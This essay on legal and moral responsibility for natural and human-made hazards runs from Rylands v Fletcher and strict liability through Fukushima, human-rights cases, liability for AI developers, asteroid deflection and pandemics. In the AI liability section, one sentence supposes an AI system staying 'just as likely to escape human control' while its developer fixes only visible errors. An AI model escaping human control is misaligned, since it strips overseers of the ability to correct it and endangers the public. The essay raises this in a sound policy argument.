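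The House of Lords relied on both cases in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks had hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill. Under the site were old mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish. The water broke through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands and Horrocks had not been careless themselves, but the judges held them liable because people who bring something onto their land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it there at their peril. Lord Cairns said that if the water had collected naturally, Fletcher could not have complained, and it would have been up to him to build a barrier.

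The Lords in *Rylands* asked whose act had brought the water there. Judges who cared only about preventing damage cheaply would have asked which neighbour could have kept it out at lower cost, so the Lords' reasoning fits a theory of rights better than a consequentialist one. Recent disasters may also have influenced them. A dam near Sheffield had burst in 1864 and killed about 240 people, and Cairns had advised on the compensation. When the House of Lords reconsidered the rule in *Transco v Stockport* (2003), Lord Bingham thought the judges in *Rylands* must have had the danger of reservoirs vividly in mind.

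Judges have since come to treat the two kinds of hazard more alike. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tall tree in Western Australia. The landowner had it felled but left it to burn itself out, and when the wind rose the fire spread to his neighbours' land. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held him liable. A landowner therefore has some duty to deal with a natural hazard on his land, but how much he must do depends on what he can afford. Under the *Rylands* rule, by contrast, a mill owner can't excuse a flood by showing he was too poor to build a stronger reservoir.

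English judges have also narrowed the *Rylands* rule itself. According to an Oxford University Press podcast, *Rickards v Lothian* (1913) limited it to special uses of land that increase the danger to others, and *Cambridge Water* (1994) limited it to kinds of damage that people could have foreseen. Also in 1994, Australia's highest court abolished the rule as a separate doctrine and left such cases to negligence law, which requires victims to prove carelessness. Judges evidently disagree about whether someone who took every reasonable precaution should still have to pay.

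### Which activities are abnormally dangerous

American courts often follow the *Restatements of Torts*, summaries of the law on civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. The first Restatement (1938) imposed strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, which were uncommon and carried a serious risk that even the utmost care could not remove. The Restatement (Second), published in 1977, changed the term to "abnormally dangerous" and gave courts six factors to weigh.

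Two cases illustrate the factors. In the Alaska Supreme Court case *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and set off about 80,000 pounds to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. In the Washington Supreme Court case *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp.* (1991), a firework at a Fourth of July display flew sideways 500 feet and exploded near the crowd, burning a spectator's face and injuring his eyes.

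| Factor | Explosives store | Fireworks display |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Present | Present |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Present | Present |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Present | Present |
| The activity is uncommon | Present | Present |
| The place is unsuitable | Debatable | Absent |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Present | Absent |

The Alaskan judges thought storing explosives should always bring strict liability, and went through the factors only to show that the result would be the same. They reasoned that the owners had created the risk to benefit their own business, while the victims' only connection with the business was the damage they suffered. The Washington judges likewise thought it fairer for the fireworks company to bear the loss than for the injured spectators to.

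Neither court had to find that anyone had behaved badly. A company may run a fireworks display, but it must pay for any injuries the display causes, much as someone who takes a neighbour's medicine in an emergency must pay him for it. Strict liability therefore shows that judges think people who create a risk have special obligations to those they endanger, but not that judges think creating the risk was wrong.

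The Restatement (Third) has only two requirements, according to *Strict Liability*, a set of course materials from Lewis & Clark Law School. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. Shavell (2024), an economist at Harvard Law School, calls the second requirement a serious mistake because it exempts every common activity, however dangerous. The exemption is hard to defend to victims, since a person who loses a leg in a road accident has lost as much as one who loses it to dynamite, and driving kills far more people. But Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks may explain it, since most people at risk from drivers also drive, while few people who live near explosives keep any themselves.

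### Floods that nobody expected

The judges in *Rylands* mentioned that an act of God might excuse a landowner but didn't have to decide the question. It came up eight years later in *Nichols v Marsland* (1876). The defendant had a chain of ornamental lakes that had never caused damage. On 18 June 1872, after extraordinary rain, the dams gave way and the water swept away the county's bridges downstream. The jury found that she had not been negligent and could not have anticipated such a flood, and the Court of Appeal excused her. Lord Justice Mellish accepted that she might have been able to prevent the damage if she had known the flood was coming.

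In 1917, the House of Lords made this excuse much harder to use in a dispute between the Scottish town of Greenock and the Caledonian Railway. The town had diverted a stream to make a children's paddling pool. After very heavy rain the stream overflowed, and water that the old channel would have carried away poured down a street and damaged the railway's property. The Lords held the town liable because anyone who replaces a natural channel must make sure that the new one can cope even with extraordinary rain. They also doubted whether the flood in *Nichols* should have counted as an act of God.

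There is a good economic argument for excusing people in some cases. Faure, Liu and Wibisana (2015), in *Industrial accidents, natural disasters and 'act of God'*, set out the standard model, in which the expected social cost of an accident is

E(SC) = wx + p(x)A.

Here x is the amount of care, w is the price of each unit of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and A is the harm it would do. The total is lowest at the level of care x* where

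w = −p′(x*)A,

which means that the last pound spent on care prevents exactly a pound of expected harm. An owner who has to pay for all the harm will choose this level of care in her own interest. But if an earthquake would destroy the works however careful she was, p doesn't depend on x, and making her pay won't make her any more careful.

Suppose a chemical works has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flood that would do £50 million of damage to its neighbours, an expected cost of £500,000 a year. A wall costing £200,000 a year would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the total expected cost, including the wall, to £250,000 a year. An owner who is liable for the damage will build the wall, but not if she can escape liability by calling every flood an act of God. Faure and colleagues therefore think a natural disaster should not excuse an operator who could have foreseen it and taken worthwhile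 precautions.

American judges seldom accept an act of God as an excuse. Faure and colleagues describe a company that poured oily waste into a borehole and blamed Hurricane Gloria when the waste reached a river. The company lost, partly because the hurricane was not the only cause. A Kentucky court held in 1931 that human participation, even a failure to act, "humanizes" the whole event. But in North Dakota, rainfall more than twice the heaviest expected in a century did count as an act of God.

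### When nature sets off the danger

Section 522 of the Restatement (Second) removes the act-of-God excuse for abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who carries on such an activity is liable even if an unexpectable force of nature, animal or third person causes the harm. If lightning sets off a store of explosives, the owner must pay for the neighbours' broken windows. This follows from the Alaskan judges' reasoning, because the owner chose to keep explosives where lightning might strike them and the neighbours had no say.

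However, many courts have not gone this far. A New Mexico court had already rejected the idea in *Trotter v. Callens* (1976) because it saw no good reason to deny the defence. The federal laws on oil spills and hazardous waste impose strict liability but allow a narrow act-of-God defence. In the fireworks case, the judges declined to follow the part of section 522 on third persons. They held that someone else's negligence could excuse the fireworks company only if it was unforeseeable in relation to the special danger of fireworks.

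The disagreement is about how much responsibility a person takes on by creating a danger. Even the strictest version of the rule imposes no liability for purely natural hazards. If lightning strikes an empty field and the fire spreads before anyone can react, the neighbours have nobody to sue under section 522.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami about 13 metres high at the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had defences against a flood of 5.7 metres. The water reached the emergency generators in the basement, the cooling system failed, and three reactors melted down. The tsunami was a natural event, but people had decided how high to build the wall and where to put the generators.

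Japan's nuclear compensation law makes a plant's operator pay for damage without proof of fault. The law makes an exception for "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". The government held the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), fully liable even though one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded seems as strong a candidate for the exception as any. Faure and colleagues think the government was right, because severe earthquakes are predictable on that coast and experts had reportedly warned of an accident at the plant.

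The law put no limit on what TEPCO owed, but it required the company to have only ¥120 billion available for claims. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an international body, estimated compensation for the first year alone at ¥1.25 trillion, more than ten times as much. Commercial insurance excluded this kind of natural disaster, so the government paid the ¥120 billion under a separate indemnity agreement. The government then created a fund to support TEPCO and made other nuclear companies contribute. TEPCO was still liable, but it couldn't have met its obligations alone.

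The company's former leaders fared better. Lawyers acting as prosecutors had charged three of them with negligence over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients whom rescuers had to evacuate after the accident (Arab News, 2025). One of the three died before the case ended. Newsday reports that the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of the other two in March 2025 because it considered a tsunami of that size unforeseeable. Nobody was ever held criminally responsible (The Japan Times, 2025).

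Shareholders had also sued on the company's behalf, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order in June 2025, again because it thought they could not have foreseen the tsunami. Critics object that a 2008 study for TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The judges didn't think the forecast behind that study was reliable enough to oblige the executives to act at once.

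TEPCO had to pay compensation because the tsunami was not extraordinary enough to excuse it, yet the tsunami was unusual enough to keep the company's leaders from being convicted. These outcomes are consistent because the two kinds of case raised different questions. TEPCO was liable, whether or not anyone was to blame, because it ran a dangerous plant on a dangerous coast. To convict an executive, the prosecution had to prove that he personally should have foreseen the disaster and could have prevented it. The people of Fukushima could therefore have a strong claim to compensation even if no individual had wronged them.

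### What states owe people in danger

The European Court of Human Rights has directly compared natural and human-made dangers. It has held that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to take reasonable steps to protect people from dangers that officials know about.

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993. The waste buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people, including nine members of Maşallah Öneryıldız's family. Experts had warned of such an explosion two years earlier. Two mayors received fines worth about ten euros each. The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to prevent the deaths and by failing to adequately punish those responsible.

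*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned a natural danger, mudslides that struck the town of Tyrnyauz in the Caucasus in July 2000 and killed at least eight people. Officials had not repaired a dam that mudslides had damaged the year before, or set up the observation posts that would have given residents some warning. The court found that Russia had also violated the right to life.

So a state isn't excused just because a natural hazard caused the deaths. But the judges in *Budayeva* said that courts should be more careful not to demand impossible or disproportionate efforts from states when the danger is a natural event beyond human control than when it is a dangerous human activity. This difference affected the property claims. Öneryıldız won his claim for the loss of his home and belongings, while the mudslide victims lost their claim. In *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012),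 by contrast, people whose homes flooded when officials released water from a reservoir after heavy rain won their property claim.

The judges explained the difference by how far people can control each kind of hazard, and they didn't suggest that a death in a mudslide matters less. A consequentialist could accept this explanation, because closing a rubbish tip is usually easier than stopping a mudslide. The explanation also implies that the difference shrinks as people learn to control natural hazards. If governments could deflect an asteroid for the price of a motorway, a court following *Budayeva* would have little reason to be lenient with a state that refused to contribute.

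### Strict liability for artificial intelligence

The American law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat the most capable AI systems as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing them to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. An American victim now usually has to prove negligence, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains. This may be impossible if nobody knows why a system acted as it did. The Washington judges faced a similar problem, because the explosion had destroyed the evidence of what went wrong with the fireworks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should document their safety measures, since secrecy makes it hard to establish who should be liable.

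A company could reply that AI can't be abnormally dangerous because hundreds of millions of people use it. The fireworks company similarly argued that fireworks are a common way to celebrate the Fourth of July. The majority answered that many people watch fireworks but few set off public displays. By that reasoning, training a very powerful AI system is also uncommon. One judge agreed with the result but thought the relevant activity was watching, so a future court might side with the AI companies.

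Other scholars prefer to improve the law of negligence. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) describe how existing American law could apply to developers whose systems cause large-scale harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule like the one for defective products, which would help victims who can't identify a careless decision. He also argued, in an article with two co-authors, that tort law should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability deals directly with the central problem.

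The main advantage of strict liability is that it can affect how much of a dangerous activity a company undertakes. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to build fewer dangerous systems. Under strict liability, each additional system increases the damages it can expect to pay. This may also discourage useful work, since developers don't receive all the benefits their systems bring to other people.

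American states have taken different approaches to harm caused by AI. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their systems. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, a defence that would have worked somewhat like an act-of-God defence. Another California law, from 2025, requires developers of the most capable systems to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't give victims a new right to compensation. A 2026 Illinois bill would protect developers from liability for certain very large disasters if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

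The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects even if they weren't negligent. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, but a court may presume this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence is similar to the one that worked for the owner of the ornamental lakes, and it may protect AI companies when their systems fail in ways that nobody understands.

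Many victims would live outside the country where a company is based. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to who should compensate victims of AI harms that cross borders. A project that endangers everyone on Earth is the extreme example, since most people at risk couldn't vote for the legislators who permitted it and might find it hard to sue in the company's home courts.

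### Damages that nobody could collect

Every liability rule depends on somebody surviving to make a claim. In the standard model, an owner takes the right amount of care because she expects to pay the full harm, A. In practice she minimises

wx + p(x)L,

where L is the amount she would really have to pay. When L is smaller than A, she takes too little care. After an extinction L is zero, and the cheapest amount of care, as far as the law is concerned, is none at all.

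For example, suppose a company worth $1 trillion could remove a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction by spending $1 billion on safeguards. At $10 million a life, the risk to eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion, so the safeguards are worth buying. But even if somebody survived to sue, the company could lose no more than the $1 trillion it owns, so its expected cost from liability is only $1 million. The directors have another reason to be careful, since they would die too, but people who are willing to risk their own lives for a fortune may not give enough weight to everyone else's.

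In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that compensation would not be feasible in catastrophic cases, which account for most of the expected harm. He proposes that courts collect the money earlier, by adding *punitive damages* (a payment beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The added payment would reflect the catastrophe that didn't happen.

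Suppose the same carelessness creates a probability p of extinction and a probability q of a smaller accident whose victims can sue. To make the company face the full expected harm, the punitive damages, M, have to satisfy

qM = pA, so that M = pA / q.

In the example, pA is $80 billion. If the chance of a smaller accident is one in ten, the damages should be $800 billion, which would nearly bankrupt the company. If the chance is one in 1,000, they should be $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. A company is therefore less able to pay the damages for each of these warning accidents when they are rarer.

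This is why Weil also wants compulsory insurance. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, describes insurance requirements that would increase with a system's dangerous capabilities, with punitive damages for uninsurable risks. An insurer that might have to pay billions would want to inspect a system before its release and could charge careless developers more. But insurers may refuse to cover the risks that matter most, as they did with tsunamis at Japanese nuclear plants. If no one will sell the insurance, a law requiring it amounts to a ban, which may be the right result for some projects.

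The size of the damages could also raise legal problems. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. It has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have done, and in 1993 it upheld a $10 million award where the actual loss was $19,000. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who aren't parties to the case. If judges applied that rule to risks, they would have to ignore nearly all of the eight billion people the company endangered.

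Liability might also give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots while doing little about the catastrophic risk, as Weil conceded when discussing *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* online. For instance, a developer might stop its system from making embarrassing mistakes in hospitals but leave it just as likely to escape human control. Weil therefore wants the size of the punitive damages to depend heavily on how far preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the number of hospital accidents would halve the chance of catastrophe, the damages should be high, and if it would leave that chance unchanged, there should be none. This is sensible, but a court would have to estimate how two probabilities are related when experts can't agree on either.

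Chen and colleagues are less optimistic. In their economic model of AI products, liability can lead companies to take the right amount of care about general risks, but it can't fully do so when companies need to do research aimed specifically at extreme risks. Regulation limiting those risks may do better. A regulator can refuse permission before anybody is hurt. A court can sometimes order a project to stop beforehand too, as plaintiffs asked judges to do with particle colliders, but it then has to decide how likely a disaster is without any accident to examine.

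## Natural hazards that people have learned to prevent

Russia was held responsible for deaths in the Tyrnyauz mudslides, although no official had started the mudslides. The idea that people share responsibility for natural disasters goes back at least to the Lisbon earthquake of 1 November 1755. According to *Paths of Providence*, Lisbon was the fourth largest city in Europe, with about 275,000 inhabitants, and only about 3,000 of its 20,000 buildings remained habitable. Tens of thousands of people died. Voltaire wrote a poem about the disaster that attacked the optimistic philosophy of Alexander Pope and Leibniz, which held that all is for the best.

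Jean-Jacques Rousseau disagreed in a letter of August 1756, abridged in English as *Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*. He pointed out that nature had not crowded 20,000 houses of six or seven storeys together. If people had lived further apart, most of them could have fled at the first shock. He added that many died because they stayed to save their clothes, papers or money.

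Rousseau wanted to defend God, not to accuse Lisbon's builders. *Rousseau versus Voltaire on Optimism* explains that his letter defended the view Voltaire had attacked. For that defence, he needed to show only that human choices had contributed to the deaths, whether or not anyone was to blame. Someone who goes back for her papers, for example, may make a fatal mistake without wronging anybody. The builders knew that the ground could shake, since an earthquake in 1531 had killed thousands, but they had little idea which kinds of house would stay up.

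After the 1755 Lisbon earthquake, Portugal's chief minister, the future Marquis of Pombal, sent every parish a questionnaire that asked how long the shaking had lasted and how many people had died. His engineers rebuilt the centre of Lisbon with wider streets and put flexible timber frames inside the walls. From then on, a landlord who left out the frame to save money was partly responsible if an earthquake brought his house down.

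### Hazard and vulnerability

In 1976 Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner turned Rousseau's remark into a research programme with "Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters", a short article in *Nature*. They argued that disasters had become more frequent and deadly, especially in poor countries, and that because no change in geology or climate could explain this, people must have become more vulnerable. In *Unnatural hazards*, Kelman and Golding set out the view now standard among disaster researchers. A disaster needs both a hazard and vulnerable people, and because the same hazard sometimes causes a disaster and sometimes doesn't, they conclude that disasters do not come from nature.

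Two earthquakes in 2010 suggest that strict building codes can prevent many deaths. The one in Haiti had a magnitude of 7.0 and killed more than 100,000 people on most estimates. The one in Chile six weeks later had a magnitude of 8.8 and released about 500 times as much energy, but it killed only about 500 people. Chile had enforced strict building codes for decades and Haiti had not. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Haitian earthquake struck close to the capital and the Chilean one began under the sea.

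Suppose a city of 100,000 people has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a severe earthquake. If the earthquake would kill a tenth of the residents in their present houses, it causes 100 deaths a year on average. If it would kill only one in 1,000 of them in reinforced houses, the average falls to one. Reinforcing the houses would therefore prevent 99 deaths a year. We can't attribute those 99 to people and the other one to nature, because none of the 100 would happen without the earthquake. Somebody is to blame for the 99 deaths only if somebody ought to have paid to reinforce the houses.

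The slogan that disasters aren't natural can hide who is to blame. A family that can afford only a flimsy house and a minister who takes bribes from builders both make a city more vulnerable, but only the minister has done wrong. The slogan is also less useful for the largest hazards. No building code would protect a city from an asteroid ten kilometres wide, so people can prevent that disaster only by keeping the asteroid from hitting Earth.

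### When a misfortune becomes an injustice

In *Giving Injustice Its Due* (1989), the political theorist Judith Shklar takes from Cicero a distinction between active injustice, which is breaking a law or custom, and passive injustice, which is letting a wrong happen when one could easily have prevented it. In her main example, a supermarket cashier gives a shopper $2.50 too little change and brushes off his complaint. The manager doesn't want to correct an employee in front of strangers, and the small claims court won't hear cases below $5. The next customer in the queue has seen everything but says nothing. Shklar thinks this customer has the least excuse, because the manager and the court have other responsibilities.

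She thought passive injustice was much worse in a public official, such as a ruler who does nothing to prevent or mitigate natural disasters. She thought the duty to act came from a person's role as a citizen or official, not from charity or any general theory of right and wrong. This suggests that an ordinary passer-by who walks past the gas seep behind the chemical plant may only have been unhelpful, but a town safety inspector who does the same has failed the people she works for.

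In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), Shklar denied any fixed line between misfortune and injustice. Yack (1991), in *Injustice and the Victim's Voice*, explains that in Shklar's view an earthquake is a misfortune, but also an injustice if less complacent officials could have prevented much of the suffering. Victims and officials tend to disagree about how much could have been prevented, which depends partly on technology. According to Yack, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum suggested that a better theory of justice could spell out what officials owe. Shklar thought we know too little for any such rule to work.

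She was right that the line moves, but it can still be clear at a particular time. If an engineer has told a mayor which schools would collapse in an earthquake, the mayor can't excuse himself by appealing to the limits of human knowledge.

### Can a government do nothing?

The American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, go further than Shklar. They doubt that the distinction between acts and omissions makes sense for governments. A government always has rules in force, and keeping them is as much a choice as changing them. When the law lets a factory pollute the air, for example, the government has acted by giving the factory a right to pollute. It is also not much of a defence that officials don't intend the deaths, since they may still know that people will die, as regulators do when they refuse to adopt a car-safety rule.

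Sunstein and Vermeule applied this reasoning to the death penalty. They assumed, from one study, that each execution prevents about eighteen murders, and argued that a government that refuses to execute murderers is then choosing the larger number of deaths. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, calls the evidence for deterrence highly suspect. Her main objection is that, although governments have special duties, a murder that a government failed to deter is not morally equivalent to an execution, which is a purposeful killing by the government. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that the same logic would justify other violations of human rights.

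Both objections are strong against executions but weak against asteroid searches, because a government has to kill someone to deter murder by execution, whereas it can search for asteroids without harming anyone. Someone can therefore agree with Steiker that killing is worse than failing to protect people, and still hold a government responsible for failing to protect them.

Sunstein and Vermeule face a harder problem because governments leave a great many things undone. A government that spends its last £100 million on either a hospital or a telescope has chosen not to fund the other. We still need some way to tell which of those choices would be wrong.

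### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

Until the late twentieth century, nobody could reasonably have blamed a government for ignoring asteroids. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. It reached that target around 2011. By then the US Congress had asked it to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but NASA missed that deadline, with more than half still unfound. By December 2025 it was tracking over 40,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, according to Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*.

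A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives its width as roughly 60 metres, enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity. On 27 January 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) reports that the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning two days later. The estimate rose to 3.1% in February and then fell almost to zero within days.

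The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can change even when nothing has happened to the asteroid. Astronomers work out a range of places where it could be on the critical date, and the chance of an impact is roughly the share of that range that the Earth takes up. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if the range is 1.27 million kilometres long and every place in it is equally likely, the chance is 1%. If better observations shorten the range to 410,000 kilometres with the Earth still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the Earth lies outside the range, the chance drops to zero.

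Astronomers still gave the asteroid a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and NASA (2026) ruled out that collision too. The asteroid should pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon.

Officials fulfilled their duty in this case just by observing the asteroid. If they had deflected it immediately, when it still had a 97% chance of missing Earth, they might have caused an impact that would not otherwise have happened.

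### How to move an asteroid

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits the larger asteroid Didymos. The mission, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), cost about $325 million. NASA would have counted a 73-second change in the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit as a success, and the impact shortened that time by about 33 minutes. Debris flying off the surface added to the push.

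DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, but a small push has a large effect if it comes early enough. For an asteroid orbiting the Sun, a standard approximation is

d ≈ 3vt,

where v is the change in speed along its path, t is the time until the expected impact and d is how far the asteroid ends up from where it would have been. Ten years after a push like DART's, d is about 2,600 kilometres, which might not be enough. After 25 years it is about 6,400 kilometres, the radius of the Earth. So a government that saves money on telescopes may find out about an asteroid too late for any spacecraft to deflect it. It could not then excuse itself by saying that it was unable to act.

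### Moving the danger to another country

Before astronomers know where an asteroid will land, they can usually draw a narrow strip of possible landing places. The strip for 2024 YR4 ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. Deflecting an asteroid moves its landing point along the strip and eventually off the edge of the Earth. If the push is too weak, the asteroid still hits the Earth but in a different place, perhaps a different country. The Association of Space Explorers, an organisation of astronauts, warned of this in a 2008 report.

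Suppose an asteroid is certain to land in one country and kill a million people. A spacecraft has a 95% chance of making it miss the Earth, but a 5% chance of moving it only far enough to hit another country and kill a million people there. The mission reduces the expected number of deaths from a million to 50,000, so a consequentialist would launch it. But although the asteroid is a natural hazard, the launch would impose a 1 in 20 risk of death on people in the second country, who were in no danger before.

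People in the second country couldn't accept the justification that a mission lowers everyone's risk, because this one raises theirs. But they might have accepted a general rule permitting such missions before anyone had seen the asteroid. At that stage, each country is as likely to need saving as to be put in danger, and the rule makes everyone safer. Once astronomers know the path, the second country can only lose, so governments have a good reason to agree on the rule early. They could also agree to push the asteroid in the direction that endangers fewer people, to send spare spacecraft, and to help evacuate the places at risk.

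Compensation is less certain. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers damage by an asteroid that the object has moved. These problems don't arise with an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, because nobody is safer if it lands somewhere else.

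### Sagan and Ostro's warning

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Far more asteroids pass close to the Earth than hit it, so a government or group that wanted a weapon would have many to choose from. Sagan and Ostro supported the search for asteroids but thought it dangerous to build the technology to deflect them before anyone needed it.

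Let p be the natural chance of an extinction-level impact in a century, e the share of it that a deflection system would remove, and m the chance that somebody uses the system to cause such an impact. The system makes people safer only if

m < ep.

Ord estimates that the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth in the coming century is at most about 1 in 150 million. If the deflection system removed 90% of that risk, it would do more harm than good unless the chance of misuse was below about 1 in 167 million, and nobody could honestly promise that about any powerful technology.

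However, an asteroid makes a poor weapon. It might take decades to arrive, other countries could see it coming and push it back, and a government able to redirect it probably has nuclear missiles already. Protection against smaller asteroids is also easier to justify because they hit more often. Sagan and Ostro's warning is most convincing against a powerful deflection system kept ready when no large asteroid is approaching. Governments can usually wait to build one, since they would probably have decades of notice before a large asteroid hit, although they might have only months for a comet from the outer solar system.

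### The last death from smallpox

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, although doctors had known how to vaccinate against it since 1796. In 1967, when it was still killing about two million people a year, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The campaign cost roughly $300 million. Even if it had saved only as many people as smallpox was killing in one year, it would have cost about $150 per life saved. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977.

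Smallpox had been a natural hazard for thousands of years, but by 1978 the only risk left was one that people imposed on others. In September of that year, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of the disease. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus, and an official inquiry concluded that she had caught it from there. How it reached her remains unclear, and a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still officially hold stocks of the virus, and any new outbreak would almost certainly happen because somebody had let it out.

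### Warnings before Covid-19

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the WHO and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Within months Covid-19 had reached most countries, and many lacked masks, tests and workable plans. De Gruyter's *Injustice in the Era of Covid-19* applies Shklar's idea to the pandemic. A disease that would have been only a misfortune a century ago can now be an injustice if officials could have responded but didn't.

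This complaint applies wherever the virus came from. If it escaped from a laboratory, the laboratory is greatly to blame, but so is a health minister who let the stock of masks run out. But the warning was general, with no date or place. Governments had a reason to keep masks and plans ready, but they couldn't tell from the warning when to close their borders.

In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing poorer countries for pandemics would take about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding, or $1.30 for each person on Earth. If a pandemic that kills 15 million people comes once a century, and this money would prevent a tenth of the deaths, it would save an average of 15,000 lives a year at $700,000 each. That is far below the $6.5 million at which American regulators have valued a life, though a poor country might save more lives by spending the money on malaria.

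### Research that adds a risk to remove one

Some scientists study how animal viruses might become able to spread among people, hoping to improve vaccines and warnings. An accident could start the pandemic that the research is meant to prevent. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of the riskiest work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic, which would mean an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such research, replied that they had ignored his laboratory's safety measures and that the true risk was many orders of magnitude smaller.

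A year of laboratory work reduces the total risk only if it prevents more pandemics than it causes. If natural pandemics come once every 50 years and are as deadly as accidental ones, a laboratory would have to reduce the natural risk by 0.5% for every year it operates, using Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, or by 5%, using their higher one. A second laboratory doing similar work adds the same risk but probably discovers less.

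If the research lowered everyone's risk, the laboratory could defend it in the same way that the space agency defends a deflection that makes everyone safer. But the agency can identify an asteroid and calculate its path, while the laboratory has to guess which virus would have spread and whether its findings would have stopped it. The researchers also gain grants and careers from the work, so someone else should check their calculations. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, resumed it with a special review in 2017, and in May 2025 ordered agencies to suspend funding for the most dangerous kinds until it had a stricter policy.

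### Who has to answer for a natural hazard?

Whether people have to answer for leaving a natural hazard alone seems to depend on four conditions. They must have known about the danger, or have been able to find out with reasonable effort. They must have been able to reduce it, and doing so must have been a reasonable burden for them given the harm they could prevent. Protecting people from it must also have been part of their role.

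| Case | Knowledge | Ability | Cost | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon before 1755 | Past earthquakes, but little science | Slight | Rebuilding a city | The Crown and builders |
| A city with unsafe schools today | Engineers can identify them | High | Large, but possible over several years | City and national governments |
| Large asteroids today | Astronomers have found most of them | High if the warning comes decades ahead | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Mainly states with space agencies |
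| Smallpox in 1967 | Complete | High | About $300 million | All governments, with the WHO |
| Pandemics in 2019 | A general warning | Moderate | About $10 billion a year | All governments |

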